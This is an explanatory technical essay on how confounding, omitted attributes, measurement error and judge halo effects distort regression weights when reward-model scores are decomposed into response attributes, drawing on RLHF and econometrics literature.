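# Confounding and omitted attributes when reward model scores are decomposed from observed responses

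## Reward scores, response attributes and the questions a weight can answer

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number scoring how good the response is. AI developers use reward models as a stand-in for human judgment when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's request. They collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them. Then they have the language model respond to many prompts, score each response with the reward model, and adjust the language model to write more responses that score well. Researchers call the language model the policy in this last step.

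Developers want to know which attributes of a response raise its reward score, because the score steers the policy. This is hard to learn from the network itself. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) calls reward models "large black boxes". Analysts therefore often measure attributes of many responses, such as length, thoroughness, confidence and correctness, and regress the scores on them. The coefficient of an attribute is its attribute weight. This weight can differ from the amount the attribute itself adds to the score, because attributes occur together. Thorough answers are usually long, so if thoroughness raises the score and an analyst measures only length, length will get a positive weight even if it has no effect of its own.

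### How a reward model learns, and what its scores leave open

The training data consist of prompts with two responses each, one that an annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that the chosen response $y_c$ beats the rejected one $y_r$ is then

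$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance of being chosen, and a lead of three points gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Lambert describes the network as normally a language model with a small extra layer that converts its last internal state into the score.

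Only the difference between two scores enters the formula. Adding five points to every response to one prompt changes no prediction, which is why Jiang and colleagues find no clear meaning in a raw score outside a comparison. A reward model could give every answer about cooking two extra points, and answers about tax law none, without any effect on its accuracy. If the cooking answers also happen to be shorter, a regression that pools all prompts will attribute some of those two points to brevity. A within-prompt comparison removes this offset because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

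The policy does not respond to such offsets either. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write the training objective as the average score minus a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference model. The policy that does best under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each response's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The factor applies to the whole response, so if high-scoring responses tend to contain bullet points, bullet points become more common, regardless of why those responses scored well.

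### Setting up an observational decomposition

An observational decomposition estimates attribute weights from unaltered responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) does this with scores from people rather than from a reward model. It uses PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 participants rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered the same opening prompt, so ratings can be compared within a prompt.

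From the text of each response they computed twelve attributes by rule. Length was the logarithm of the word count. Formatting was a count of lines with lists, headings or bold type, also on a log scale. Other rules counted refusal phrases, or measured how close the response lay to the prompt in a numerical representation of meaning. They subtracted each conversation's average from every attribute and divided by the remaining standard deviation, which puts word counts and phrase counts on one scale. Then they fitted

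$$\text{rating}_{cj} = a_c + b_1 x_{1,cj} + \dots + b_{12}\, x_{12,cj} + w_{cj} + d_{cj} + e_{cj}.$$

The left side is the participant's rating of response $j$ in conversation $c$, and $x_{1,cj}$ to $x_{12,cj}$ are the amounts of the twelve attributes in that response, with weights $b_1$ to $b_{12}$. The terms $a_c$, $w$ and $d$ are baselines for the conversation, the model that wrote the response and the response's position on the screen, and $e$ is the residual. The weight was 5.56 rating points per standard deviation for length and 0.05 for cautionary phrases. The same equation decomposes a reward model when the model's score replaces the participant's rating.

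Rules can count words but are bad at measuring attributes like thoroughness, so analysts often have a language model judge which response has more of an attribute. *JudgeProfile* (2026) does this for 87 attributes. It models choices instead of scores, with a separate logistic regression for each of 19 language-model judges. Each regression uses the attributes on which two responses differ to predict which one the judge picks. Regressing the score difference within each pair on the attribute differences follows the same logic.

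The analyst has to choose the attributes. For a method that edits responses, Jiang and colleagues chose fifteen, including assertiveness, clarity, correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. They took some from earlier work and got others by prompting language models. These are reasonable sources, but they don't guarantee that the list covers every attribute that affects the score.

The choice of responses matters as much as the list. Lamparth and colleagues make this point with a definition. They call the vector of weights in the best linear approximation of the reward the "linear reliance",

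$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r],$$

where $\Phi$ is the list of attributes as a column vector, and the averages run over the audit distribution, meaning the set of responses on which the analyst examines the reward model. Change the attributes in $\Phi$, or the responses behind the averages, and $g$ changes while the reward model stays exactly as it was. A weight is therefore a statistic of three things together, and a phrase like "this reward model's weight on length" leaves two of them out.

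### Three questions for one number

Analysts commonly use a single weight to answer three questions: which attributes accompany high scores, how the score would change if one attribute alone changed, and what a policy trained on the score will write more of.

Which attributes accompany a high score is a question about association. For an attribute $W$ that a response either has or lacks, the simplest measure is $\mathbb{E}[r \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid W=0]$, the difference in average score between responses with $W$ and responses without it. This measure needs no causal assumptions. It describes one reward model on one set of responses, which is enough for predicting scores on similar responses.

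The effect of changing one attribute alone is a counterfactual effect. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define it as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(X, Y(1)) - r(X, Y(0))\big],$$

where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are two versions of one response, alike in everything except the attribute. A dataset contains at most one of the two versions, so the analyst has to infer the other from different responses or produce it by rewriting. The definition also leaves room for different averages. Taking helpfulness out of helpful responses may cost more, or less, than adding it to unhelpful ones would gain, and Reber and colleagues see no general reason for the two to agree.

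What a policy will write more of is a matter of covariance. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, start from the theory of policy updates. After one small training step in which probabilities shift exponentially with reward, the average amount of attribute $f_k$ changes by roughly

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f_k] \approx \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(f_k, r),$$

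with $\eta$ the size of the step and the covariance taken among the policy's own responses to the same prompt. Nothing in the formula requires $f_k$ to be the cause of the reward.

These questions can have quite different answers. Suppose, for example, that a reward model gives two points to any thorough response and none to a thin one, and ignores length. Suppose also that, for some prompt, most of the thorough responses are long and most of the thin ones are short.

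| Kind of response | Share before training | Score | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough and long | 40% | 2 | 72% |
| Thorough and short | 10% | 2 | 18% |
| Thin and long | 10% | 0 | 2% |
| Thin and short | 40% | 0 | 8% |

The last column is calculated from the formula for the best policy, with $\beta$ at about 0.91. At that value, two extra points of score multiply a response's relative probability by nine. Before training, long responses average 1.6 points and short ones 0.4, a difference of 1.2. Changing only a response's length would not raise its score, but training still increases the share of long responses from 50% to 74%.

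Regressing the score on length alone gives length a weight of 1.2. Adding thoroughness to the regression reduces that weight to exactly zero. Zero is the correct effect of changing length alone, but it is misleading as a forecast of how training will change the length of the policy's responses. The weight of 1.2 overstates the effect but correctly predicts the direction of that change. Better controls therefore improve a weight as an estimate of the causal effect, but can make it a worse guide to training. Reber and colleagues concede that it is "not completely clear" how a causal effect on the score carries over to the behavior of a trained model, and in experiments by Wang and colleagues, covariances predicted that behavior better than counterfactual effects did.

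### Where the confounding comes from

In a drug study, confounding occurs when patients who take the drug differ from those who do not in some other way that also affects their recovery. Researchers usually worry about causes that nobody recorded, such as income or an undiagnosed illness.

Confounding takes a different form with a reward model, because the score is a function of the prompt and the response text. The identity of the language model that wrote the response, or the effort behind it, can affect the score only through the words. So everything that confounds the effect of an attribute lies in the text, where the analyst can in principle see it. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) studies the same situation for human readers. Unlike with a reward model, researchers must create this situation by assigning annotators to texts at random,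 which removes any link between who reads a text and what the text is like.

Attributes are correlated because of how people or language models wrote the responses and how the responses were selected. A capable model, for example, may write answers that are longer, better organized and more accurate. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) describes the resulting problem in terms of backdoor paths, which arise when other properties of the text are correlated with the property under study and also affect the outcome. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which tends to come with positive emotion. The "natural" effect of optimism therefore includes part of the effect of positive emotion, while the "isolated" effect is that of optimism alone. Reber and colleagues imagine an evaluation set in which the very negative responses also have more typos and sloppier formatting.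 Comparing average scores could then produce a large estimated effect of sentiment even for a reward model that does not respond to sentiment.

The association between an attribute and preference can reverse from one dataset to another. In *JudgeProfile*, picking the more verbose of two responses matches the preference labels 79% of the time in the Nectar dataset but 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K. The reversal comes partly from differences in the labels and partly from how the datasets' builders paired the responses, so it is not a clean demonstration of confounding. It is still a reason for caution when applying a verbosity weight estimated on one dataset to another.

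A regression cannot settle whether a correlation counts as "spurious". *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) calls an attribute spurious when its association with a preference label runs through something other than the quality of the work, such as the way the data were captured or selected. This is a judgment about which paths ought to count, so two analysts could agree on every coefficient and still disagree about whether an attribute is spurious.

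Even if all the confounding lies in the text, an analyst can't remove it by controlling for the full text. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) illustrates the problem with tone. A message's words determine whether it is polite or rude, so holding all the words fixed leaves no polite and rude versions to compare. This violates the condition statisticians call overlap, which requires that responses alike in every controlled respect still differ in the attribute of interest. The analyst has to control for some summary of the text instead, and whatever the summary omits can confound the result.

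Human ratings also depend on things outside the text. Chen and colleagues needed a term for screen position because where a response appears might affect its rating. Raters also differ in what they reward. Participants whose other conversations contained more requests for shorter answers gave length less weight, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation in the balance of such requests. A weight from human ratings is therefore an average over people and can change with the mix of people. A reward model that scores one response at a time is a single rater, and its scores don't depend on screen position. When a language-model judge compares two answers side by side, their order may affect its decision, and a widely used judging prompt that Lambert reproduces instructs the judge not to let this happen.

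Reward models learn from human choices, so their scores may well reflect raters' habits. But if raters liked long answers and the reward model now gives answers extra points for length, then length has a real effect on the score, and an analyst who finds that effect has not been misled by a confounder.

### What it means to change one attribute alone

"The same response, only longer" often has no definite meaning, although the discussion so far assumes that it does. One can lengthen an answer by repeating a point, adding pleasantries, using more words per sentence, or explaining more. Explaining more also changes thoroughness. The other edits hold thoroughness roughly fixed, but a reward model may well treat them differently. The effect of length with thoroughness held fixed therefore has no single value until someone specifies the edit. Wang and colleagues face the same difficulty when they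 measure effects by deletion. They can delete headers or a closing summary and leave every other character in place, but they cannot delete length this way, so they track it as a feature without estimating its counterfactual effect.

Broader attributes have a milder form of the problem. Reber and colleagues compare an instruction to rewrite a response "to be more helpful" with one that also asks for additional relevant information. The two instructions produce different texts, so they define different attributes under the same name. Reber and colleagues regard some such ambiguity as unavoidable, and advise reading the rewrites and refining the instruction until it does what the analyst intended.

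In an observational decomposition, the measurement defines the attribute. Chen and colleagues counted numbers and capitalized words per hundred words as a proxy for "factual and informative". The count had almost no association with how factual and informative participants found a response (0.01 on a standardized scale), while length had a clearer one (0.09). An analyst who entered the count as "factuality" could therefore attribute part of the effect of perceived factuality to length. The choice of measure also affected whether people who called an attribute important appeared to reward it more. The average extra weight was 0.00 with the text proxies and 0.85 rating points when the measure was how other participants perceived the model that wrote the response. Both estimates used the same participants and ratings.

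## How omitted and correlated attributes distort regression weights

Because the regression in the earlier example left out thoroughness, it gave length a weight of 1.2 even though the reward model did not score length. Of the long responses, 80% were thorough, compared with 20% of the short ones, a difference of 0.6. Thoroughness added two points to a response's score, so length's weight was 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The same multiplication gives the error for any omitted attribute.

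### The omitted-attribute formula

Suppose that a score depends on length $L$ and thoroughness $T$,

$$r = b_L L + b_T T + e,$$

where each variable is a deviation from its average and the remainder $e$ has no correlation with either attribute. An analyst who has no measure of thoroughness regresses the score on length alone. To see what weight comes out, write thoroughness in terms of length:

$$T = dL + u.$$

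Here $d$ is the slope from a regression of thoroughness on length, and $u$ is the part of thoroughness that length does not predict. Substituting this into the first equation gives

$$r = (b_L + b_T d)\,L + (b_T u + e).$$

Least squares always leaves $u$ uncorrelated with $L$, so nothing in the last bracket correlates with length. The regression on length alone therefore returns

$$b_L^{\text{short}} = b_L + b_T\, d.$$

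The statistics textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (Ding, 2024) calls the regression with both attributes the long regression and the one with a missing attribute the short regression. The included attribute's weight in the short regression equals its true weight plus the omitted-attribute bias, which is the omitted attribute's weight times the slope of the omitted attribute on the included one. The bias is zero only if the omitted attribute has no effect on the score or no linear relation to the included one. Statisticians call this result Cochran's formula, and Ding stresses that it is pure algebra, so it holds exactly in any set of responses, whatever process produced them. The formula also doesn't depend on the number of responses, so collecting more makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

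The formula is easiest to use when the attributes are standardized to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, because the slope of one attribute on another then equals their correlation. Suppose a reward model rewards only thoroughness, with a weight of 1, and thoroughness and length correlate at 0.7. The true weight of length is 0, but a regression on length alone gives it a weight of $0 + 1 \times 0.7 = 0.7$.

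The sign can also come out wrong. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.8, confidence has a weight of −0.2, and the two correlate at 0.5 because the language models that wrote the responses were usually more confident when they were right. Confidence alone then gets

$$-0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = +0.2.$$

An analyst who leaves out correctness would report that the reward model favors confident answers, although among equally correct answers it prefers the less confident one. The sign of the weight on confidence flips when the correlation between the two attributes exceeds 0.25. Ding treats such reversals as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which an association changes direction when the analysis accounts for another variable. Leaving out confidence changes the weight of correctness much less, from 0.8 to 0.7. Attributes with weak effects are most at risk of getting the wrong sign when they are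 correlated with an omitted attribute that has a strong effect. Many of the attributes that people worry about in reward models, such as confidence or formatting, could well be of this kind.

Real decompositions include more than one attribute. The formula stays the same, except that $d$ becomes the slope on the attribute of interest in a regression of the omitted attribute on all the included ones. Suppose responses with headings are 0.8 standard deviations more thorough than those without and 0.6 standard deviations longer. Suppose also that in a regression of thoroughness on headings and length, thoroughness rises by 0.5 for each standard deviation of length. Controlling for length but not thoroughness then accounts for $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ of the 0.8 difference in thoroughness. The other 0.5 remains, so if the weight of thoroughness is 1, the estimated weight on headings is 0.5 points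 too high. Controls therefore help with an omitted attribute to the extent that they predict it.

### What a regression does when it controls for an attribute

People usually describe the weight of length in a long regression as the effect of length "holding thoroughness fixed". By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, this weight equals the slope from a two-step procedure. The first step regresses length on all the other attributes and keeps the residuals, which are the part of each response's length that the other attributes do not predict. The second step regresses the score on those residuals.

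In the confidence example, correctness predicts half a unit of confidence per unit of correctness, so the residual is confidence minus half of correctness, and its variance is $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$. The score's covariance with confidence is 0.2, and its covariance with correctness is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.7$, so its covariance with the residual is $0.2 - 0.5 \times 0.7 = -0.15$. Dividing this by the residual's variance of 0.75 gives −0.2, the true weight on confidence.

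The theorem is named for a 1933 paper by the economists Ragnar Frisch and Frederick Waugh and a 1963 paper by Michael Lovell, though the statistician Udny Yule had an early form of it in 1907. It implies that the weight on length in the long regression comes from comparing responses that are longer than their thoroughness would predict with responses that are shorter than predicted. Ding warns against taking the phrase "other conditions remaining the same" too seriously, because regression adjusts for other variables algebraically and does not hold them constant the way an experimenter sometimes can. If the responses that are longer than predicted are mostly padded, the weight describes padding and may be a poor guide to other ways of lengthening a response.

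The theorem also explains why subtracting averages within each prompt works. Ding shows that giving each group its own baseline produces the same weights as first subtracting the group's average from every variable. The subtraction removes whatever all responses to a prompt share, but not the differences between them. If the longer of two answers to a prompt is usually also more thorough, a within-prompt comparison that omits thoroughness still gives length too much weight.

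When attributes are uncorrelated, the short and long regressions give identical weights. To make correlated attributes uncorrelated before fitting, analysts usually replace one with its residual, but the weights then depend on which one they replace. Suppose an analyst keeps length as it is and replaces thoroughness with the part of thoroughness that length does not predict. The weight of thoroughness is still 1, as in the long regression, but length gets 0.7 again because the length variable now contains all the variation that the two attributes share. If the analyst instead keeps thoroughness and replaces length with its residual, length gets a weight of 0. The transformed attributes are uncorrelated in both cases, so the data give no basis for choosing between them.

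### Collinearity costs precision without causing bias

Correlation between attributes also causes trouble when the analyst has measured all of them. This is collinearity, and people often confuse it with omitted-attribute bias because both get worse as the correlation rises. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, only the part of length that the other attributes do not predict helps to determine its weight. If the others predict a share $R^2$ of its variance, only $1-R^2$ is left to learn from. With a standardized attribute, $n$ responses and a residual variance of $\sigma^2$, the sampling variance of the weight is about

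$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \times \frac{1}{1-R^2}.$$

The second fraction is the variance inflation factor. It is about 2 when length correlates with a single other attribute at 0.7, and about 10 when the correlation is 0.95. At 0.95, an analyst would need about ten times as many responses to get the same precision as with uncorrelated attributes.

The table continues the example in which only thoroughness affects the score, so the true weight of length is 0 in every row. There are 1,000 responses, and the residual standard deviation is one point.

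| Correlation of length and thoroughness | Variance inflation factor | Standard error of length's weight, both attributes included | Length's weight with thoroughness left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

At a correlation of 0.95, the long regression will typically give length a weight between −0.2 and 0.2. This range is wide, but the estimates center on the true weight of zero. Analysts sometimes respond to a high variance inflation factor by dropping one of the correlated attributes. Here, dropping the other attribute would give length a weight of 0.95 with a standard error of just 0.03, which is precise but wrong. Penalized regression, which pulls weights toward zero, is a less drastic method that also accepts some bias to gain precision.

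Collinearity also makes the errors in the two weights move in opposite directions. If length gets too much weight in one sample, thoroughness tends to get too little, so the sum of the two weights stays close to correct. In the last row of the table, each weight has a standard error of 0.10, while their sum has a standard error of 0.03. An analyst can therefore estimate quite precisely how much more a response scores when it is both longer and more thorough, but not how to divide that amount between the two attributes. The analyst can report the joint weight instead.

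A reward model's score is a function of the text, whereas a human rater might give the same response a 70 today and a 75 tomorrow. When the scores come from a reward model, the residual variance $\sigma^2$ therefore comes from attributes the analyst left out and from curves and interactions that a linear equation can't fit. Adding an attribute that affects the score but is uncorrelated with the others shrinks $\sigma^2$, which makes the other weights more precise without changing them on average, so a long list of attributes can improve precision as well as harm it.

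### Noisy controls leave part of the bias behind

Everything so far assumes that an analyst who includes thoroughness has measured it perfectly. In practice, the dataset contains a proxy, perhaps a rating from a language model. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from the attribute rather than from error. Suppose a thoroughness rating has a reliability of 0.6 and its errors are random.

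The rating then correlates with the score's thoroughness component at $\sqrt{0.6}$, or 0.77, and with length at $0.7 \times 0.77 = 0.54$. The part of length that the rating does not predict has a variance of $1 - 0.54^2 = 0.71$. Its covariance with the score is $0.70 - 0.54 \times 0.77 = 0.28$. Length therefore gets a weight of $0.28/0.71$, about 0.40, although its true weight is 0. Controlling for thoroughness with this rating removes less than half of the bias.

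For a correlation $\rho$ between the two attributes and a reliability $\alpha$, the remaining weight on length is

$$\frac{\rho\,(1-\alpha)}{1-\alpha\rho^2}.$$

When a regression includes an exact measure of one attribute and a noisy measure of a correlated one, part of the noisy attribute's effect ends up in the weight of the exact one. This systematically understates the effects of attributes that are hard to measure. A positive weight on length after controlling for rated thoroughness is therefore expected even if the reward model ignores length completely. That weight is 0.23 when the thoroughness ratings have a reliability of 0.8, and 0.13 when their reliability is 0.9.

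The psychologists Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) illustrate this problem in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. They simulated 120 days on which sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33, still statistically significant. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, ice cream sales appeared to have their own association with deaths in 92% of the runs.

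Larger samples make this kind of false finding more likely. The bias stays the same size, but the standard error shrinks, so the test rejects the true value of zero more often. For 30,000 observations, with modest correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.8 for both predictors, Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false positive rate of 25%, compared with 5% for a valid test. At a reliability of 0.4, the rate is 76%. The PRISM dataset has about that many observations, and scoring more responses with a reward model is easy. A tiny p-value on a minor attribute in such a dataset is weak evidence that the attribute has any effect of its own.

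Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate measurement error together with the weights. These models require an estimate of each measure's reliability, which is hard to establish for a language model's ratings because agreement among repeated ratings from the same judge does not establish it. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preprint on essay scoring, tested 12 language models on 2,377 essays. Averaging one or two repeated calls was enough to make a judge's scores highly consistent, but did not make them as accurate as human scoring. If a judge always rates longer responses as more thorough than they are, that error will recur in every call, and an analyst who treats the judge's consistency as reliability will correct for too little error.

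### When one judge rates every attribute

Random errors in separate measures are less serious than correlated errors, which are likely when one judge rates all of the attributes. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this pattern in human raters in 1920, and it became known as the halo effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes a later definition, "the influence of a global evaluation on evaluations of individual attributes". For example, a reader who likes a response may rate it as more correct, clearer and more thorough than it is.

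Evidence for this comes from both people and language models. In *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024), crowdworkers who rated several criteria together gave less varied scores, which suggests that they did not fully separate the criteria. Sunkavalli found that when a language model gives an essay several sub-scores in one call, they share a common impression beyond what the essay's quality explains. Requesting each sub-score in a separate call halved this halo. Using human raters instead would not obviously solve the problem. A planned comparison had suggested that the models' halo was at or above the range of trained human raters, but a check that used the same scoring instrument for both found no credible excess in the models' halo.

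Error shared between ratings affects attribute weights less predictably than random error does. Suppose a judge rates correctness and confidence, each with a reliability of 0.6, and half of the error variance in each rating comes from one shared impression of the response. Correctness has a true weight of 1, confidence has a true weight of 0, and the two attributes are actually uncorrelated. If the shared impression is unrelated to the reward score, confidence gets a weight of −0.16, because a high confidence rating is a sign that the correctness rating is inflated too, and the negative weight corrects for that. If the reward score instead rises by one point for each standard deviation of the shared impression, confidence gets a weight of +0.21. The correlation between the two ratings is 0.2 in both cases, so the analyst couldn't tell from the ratings alone which way the weight is wrong.

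The second case seems more likely when the judge and the reward model are both built on language models, since both may well give higher scores to the same features of a text. Using several judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labeled about 1,000 items with known answers. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item, and the panel was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent judges. The models were labeling items, not rating response attributes, so the exact figure may not carry over, but the result is a good reason not to assume that averaging over models cancels their errors.

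Rating one attribute per call is a sensible way to limit halo, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) adopts it as the main procedure. An analyst can also test for halo directly. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* asks a model to evaluate one attribute of something, then asks again after adding a favorable or unfavorable description of an unrelated attribute. A shift in the rating in the direction of the description indicates a halo. The same test would work for responses. For example, an analyst could add typos to an answer and check whether its correctness rating drops.

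A judge's severity doesn't affect the weights if that judge rates every response, because it is then a constant and goes into the baseline. It becomes a problem when different judges, or different versions of the same one, rate different parts of the dataset. Sunkavalli found that two models could match the human ranking of essays equally well and still differ in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. All five of the version changes that Sunkavalli examined also shifted the scores, by up to 133 points. If the judge happened to rate the longer responses after an update, the shift would look like an association between length and whatever the judge was rating.

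### Controls that change the question

Even when every attribute is measured perfectly, whether to include one in the regression depends on the question the analyst wants to answer, because some attributes are partly results of others. For example, length is partly a result of thoroughness, since covering more points takes more words.

Suppose a reward model gives thoroughness a weight of 0.5 and length a weight of 0.4, and one standard deviation of extra thoroughness makes a response 0.7 standard deviations longer. A regression that includes length gives thoroughness a weight of 0.5. If length is omitted, the omitted-attribute formula gives $0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.78$. The additional 0.28 is bias under that formula, but someone who wants to know how the score changes when writers are more thorough should count it, since their answers will in fact be longer. Statisticians call the 0.5 a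 direct effect and the 0.28 an indirect effect through length. Controlling for length removes the indirect effect, so length is a bad control for that question, though a good one for testing whether the reward model values thoroughness beyond the extra words.

When length is the attribute of interest instead, the analyst should include thoroughness, which is a confounder because it influences both the length of the response and its score. In a regression with both attributes, the weight of 0.4 is therefore the whole effect of length, while the weight of 0.5 is only part of the effect of thoroughness, so comparing the two weights doesn't justify concluding that thoroughness matters slightly more than length.

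No statistic computed from the finished responses can show which of two correlated attributes led to the other. A writer who tries to cover every relevant point ends up with a long answer, but a writer who has to fill 500 words may add points to reach that length. Either process could produce a correlation of 0.7 between thoroughness and length. The right choice of controls depends on which change to the response the analyst has in mind, so the analyst has to specify that change first.

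### One more attribute can make a weight worse

Adding an omitted attribute to a regression does not necessarily bring the other weights closer to their true values if further attributes are still missing. Suppose a reward model has a weight of 0.5 on thoroughness, −0.5 on repetition and 0 on length. Thoroughness and repetition are uncorrelated, but each correlates with length at 0.6 because both make responses longer.

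| Attributes in the regression | Weight of thoroughness | Weight of length |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | – | 0 |
| Thoroughness only | 0.50 | – |
| Thoroughness and length | 0.78 | −0.47 |
| Thoroughness, length and repetition | 0.50 | 0 |

When length is the only attribute in the regression, the two omitted attributes bias its weight by $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ and $-0.5 \times 0.6 = -0.3$. These biases cancel, so length happens to get the correct weight of 0. Adding thoroughness removes the positive bias and leaves the negative one. An analyst who saw the weight go from 0 to −0.47 would probably conclude that leaving out thoroughness had hidden a penalty for long answers, though the reward model has no such penalty.

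The lost cancellation accounts for only 0.3 of the 0.47. The rest arises because repetition explains more of the variation in length once thoroughness is in the regression. Of two equally thorough responses, the longer one is likely to be more repetitive. In the formula, the slope of repetition on length rises from 0.6 to 0.94.

This amplification can occur even when the added attribute has no effect on the score. Suppose a reward model penalizes repetition by the same 0.5 and no other attribute affects the score. Some responses are longer because they quote the user's question, and quoting correlates with length at 0.6 but not with repetition. A regression on length alone gives length a weight of −0.3. Adding the attribute "quotes the question" changes that weight to −0.47, although length's true weight is 0. The weight moves further from 0 because controlling for quoting removes variation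 in length that was unrelated to repetition.

The table shows a similar distortion in the weight on thoroughness. A regression on thoroughness alone gives the correct weight, 0.50, but adding length raises it to 0.78. Among responses of equal length, the less thorough ones often reach that length through repetition. Controlling for length therefore creates a negative correlation between thoroughness and repetition that did not exist in the full set of responses, so the weight on thoroughness also reflects the effect of having less repetition. Length is a bad control here even for estimating only the direct effect of thoroughness.

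A common robustness check is to add attributes one at a time and see whether a weight stabilizes. These examples show that a weight may move away from its true value before it moves back, and an analyst does not know how many attributes are still missing. Economists have long had the same problem when estimating house prices from the attributes on record. Sensitivity bounds are a better approach than hoping the list is complete, because they show how strong the missing attributes would have to be to overturn a result.

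### Why weights from choices shrink

Omitting attributes that are uncorrelated with the included ones does not bias a linear regression on score differences, because the slope $d$ is zero. In a logistic regression on choices, omitting them still biases the included weights toward zero.

Suppose a judge compares pairs of responses. In each pair, exactly one response cites a source, which is worth one point, and exactly one is correct, which is worth two points. Correctness is unrelated to citation. In half of the pairs, the response with the citation is also correct, so it leads by three points and wins 95% of the time. In the other half, it trails by one point and wins 27% of the time. Over all pairs, it wins 61% of the time.

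An analyst who has recorded only citations sees the 61%. A lead of 0.45 points corresponds to that probability, so a logistic regression gives citation a weight of 0.45, whereas the judge gives it 1. The weights differ even though nothing has confounded the comparison, because the curve that converts leads into probabilities flattens near 0% and 100%. Averaging the probabilities for a three-point lead and a one-point deficit therefore does not give the probability for the average lead. A linear regression on score differences averages the leads themselves, and the mean of 3 and −1 is 1, so it returns the correct weight whether or not the analyst has measured correctness.

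The shrinkage also occurs because logistic regression assumes a fixed amount of randomness in the choices. When an omitted attribute makes choices harder to predict, the model can only fit the extra randomness by making the weights smaller.

This makes logistic weights hard to compare. A second judge might also give a citation one point but ignore correctness. A regression on citations alone would give it a weight of 1, against 0.45 for the first judge, as if citations counted about twice as much for the second judge. Adding correctness to the regression would also raise the first judge's citation weight from 0.45 to 1. In a linear regression, that change would show that the two attributes were correlated, but here they are not.

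Ratios of weights within one logistic regression are safer, because an uncorrelated omitted attribute tends to shrink all the weights by a similar factor. When the analyst has only a judge's choices, a linear regression on those choices also avoids the shrinkage, but it expresses the weights in percentage points instead of points of score. Neither workaround is usually needed with a reward model, because its scores are available. Converting the scores to wins and losses before the regression discards the information that prevents the shrinkage.

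## What economists learned from pricing houses and goods by their attributes

Economists dealt with omitted attributes long before reward models existed, because they estimate the value of a good's attributes by regressing its price on them. A hedonic regression of house prices, for example, might include floor area, age and distance from the city center. Economists call each coefficient an implicit price, since nobody sells floor area or clean air separately. An observational decomposition uses the same calculation, with the reward score in place of the price.

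### Quality-adjusted price indexes

*Land as a Differentiated Factor of Production* (Palmquist, 1989) traces the method to Andrew Court's 1939 study of car prices and dates its wide use to the 1960s. One early purpose was to measure inflation while products kept improving. Suppose the average new car costs $20,000 one year and $22,000 the next, but the newer cars have 20 more horsepower. If the implicit price of one horsepower is $75, the stronger engines account for $1,500 of the increase. The remaining $500, or 2.5% of the original price, is inflation.

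Some omitted-attribute bias is acceptable for this use. Powerful cars may also have better brakes, which the analyst never recorded, so the $75 includes part of the value of the brakes. If the next year's more powerful cars have better brakes to the same extent, the adjustment covers both improvements and the index is accurate. But a manufacturer can't use the $75 to estimate how much a stronger engine alone would add to the price.

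### What an implicit price means

The method had little theory behind it until Rosen (1974), in *Hedonic Prices and Implicit Markets*, described the market that produces the prices. In this model a good is a list of attribute amounts, $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$, and buyers and sellers both face a schedule $p(z)$ that gives the lowest price of each combination. The implicit price of attribute $i$ is the slope of the schedule,

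$$p_i(z) = \frac{\partial p(z)}{\partial z_i},$$

which is the extra cost of a product with slightly more of that attribute and the same amount of everything else.

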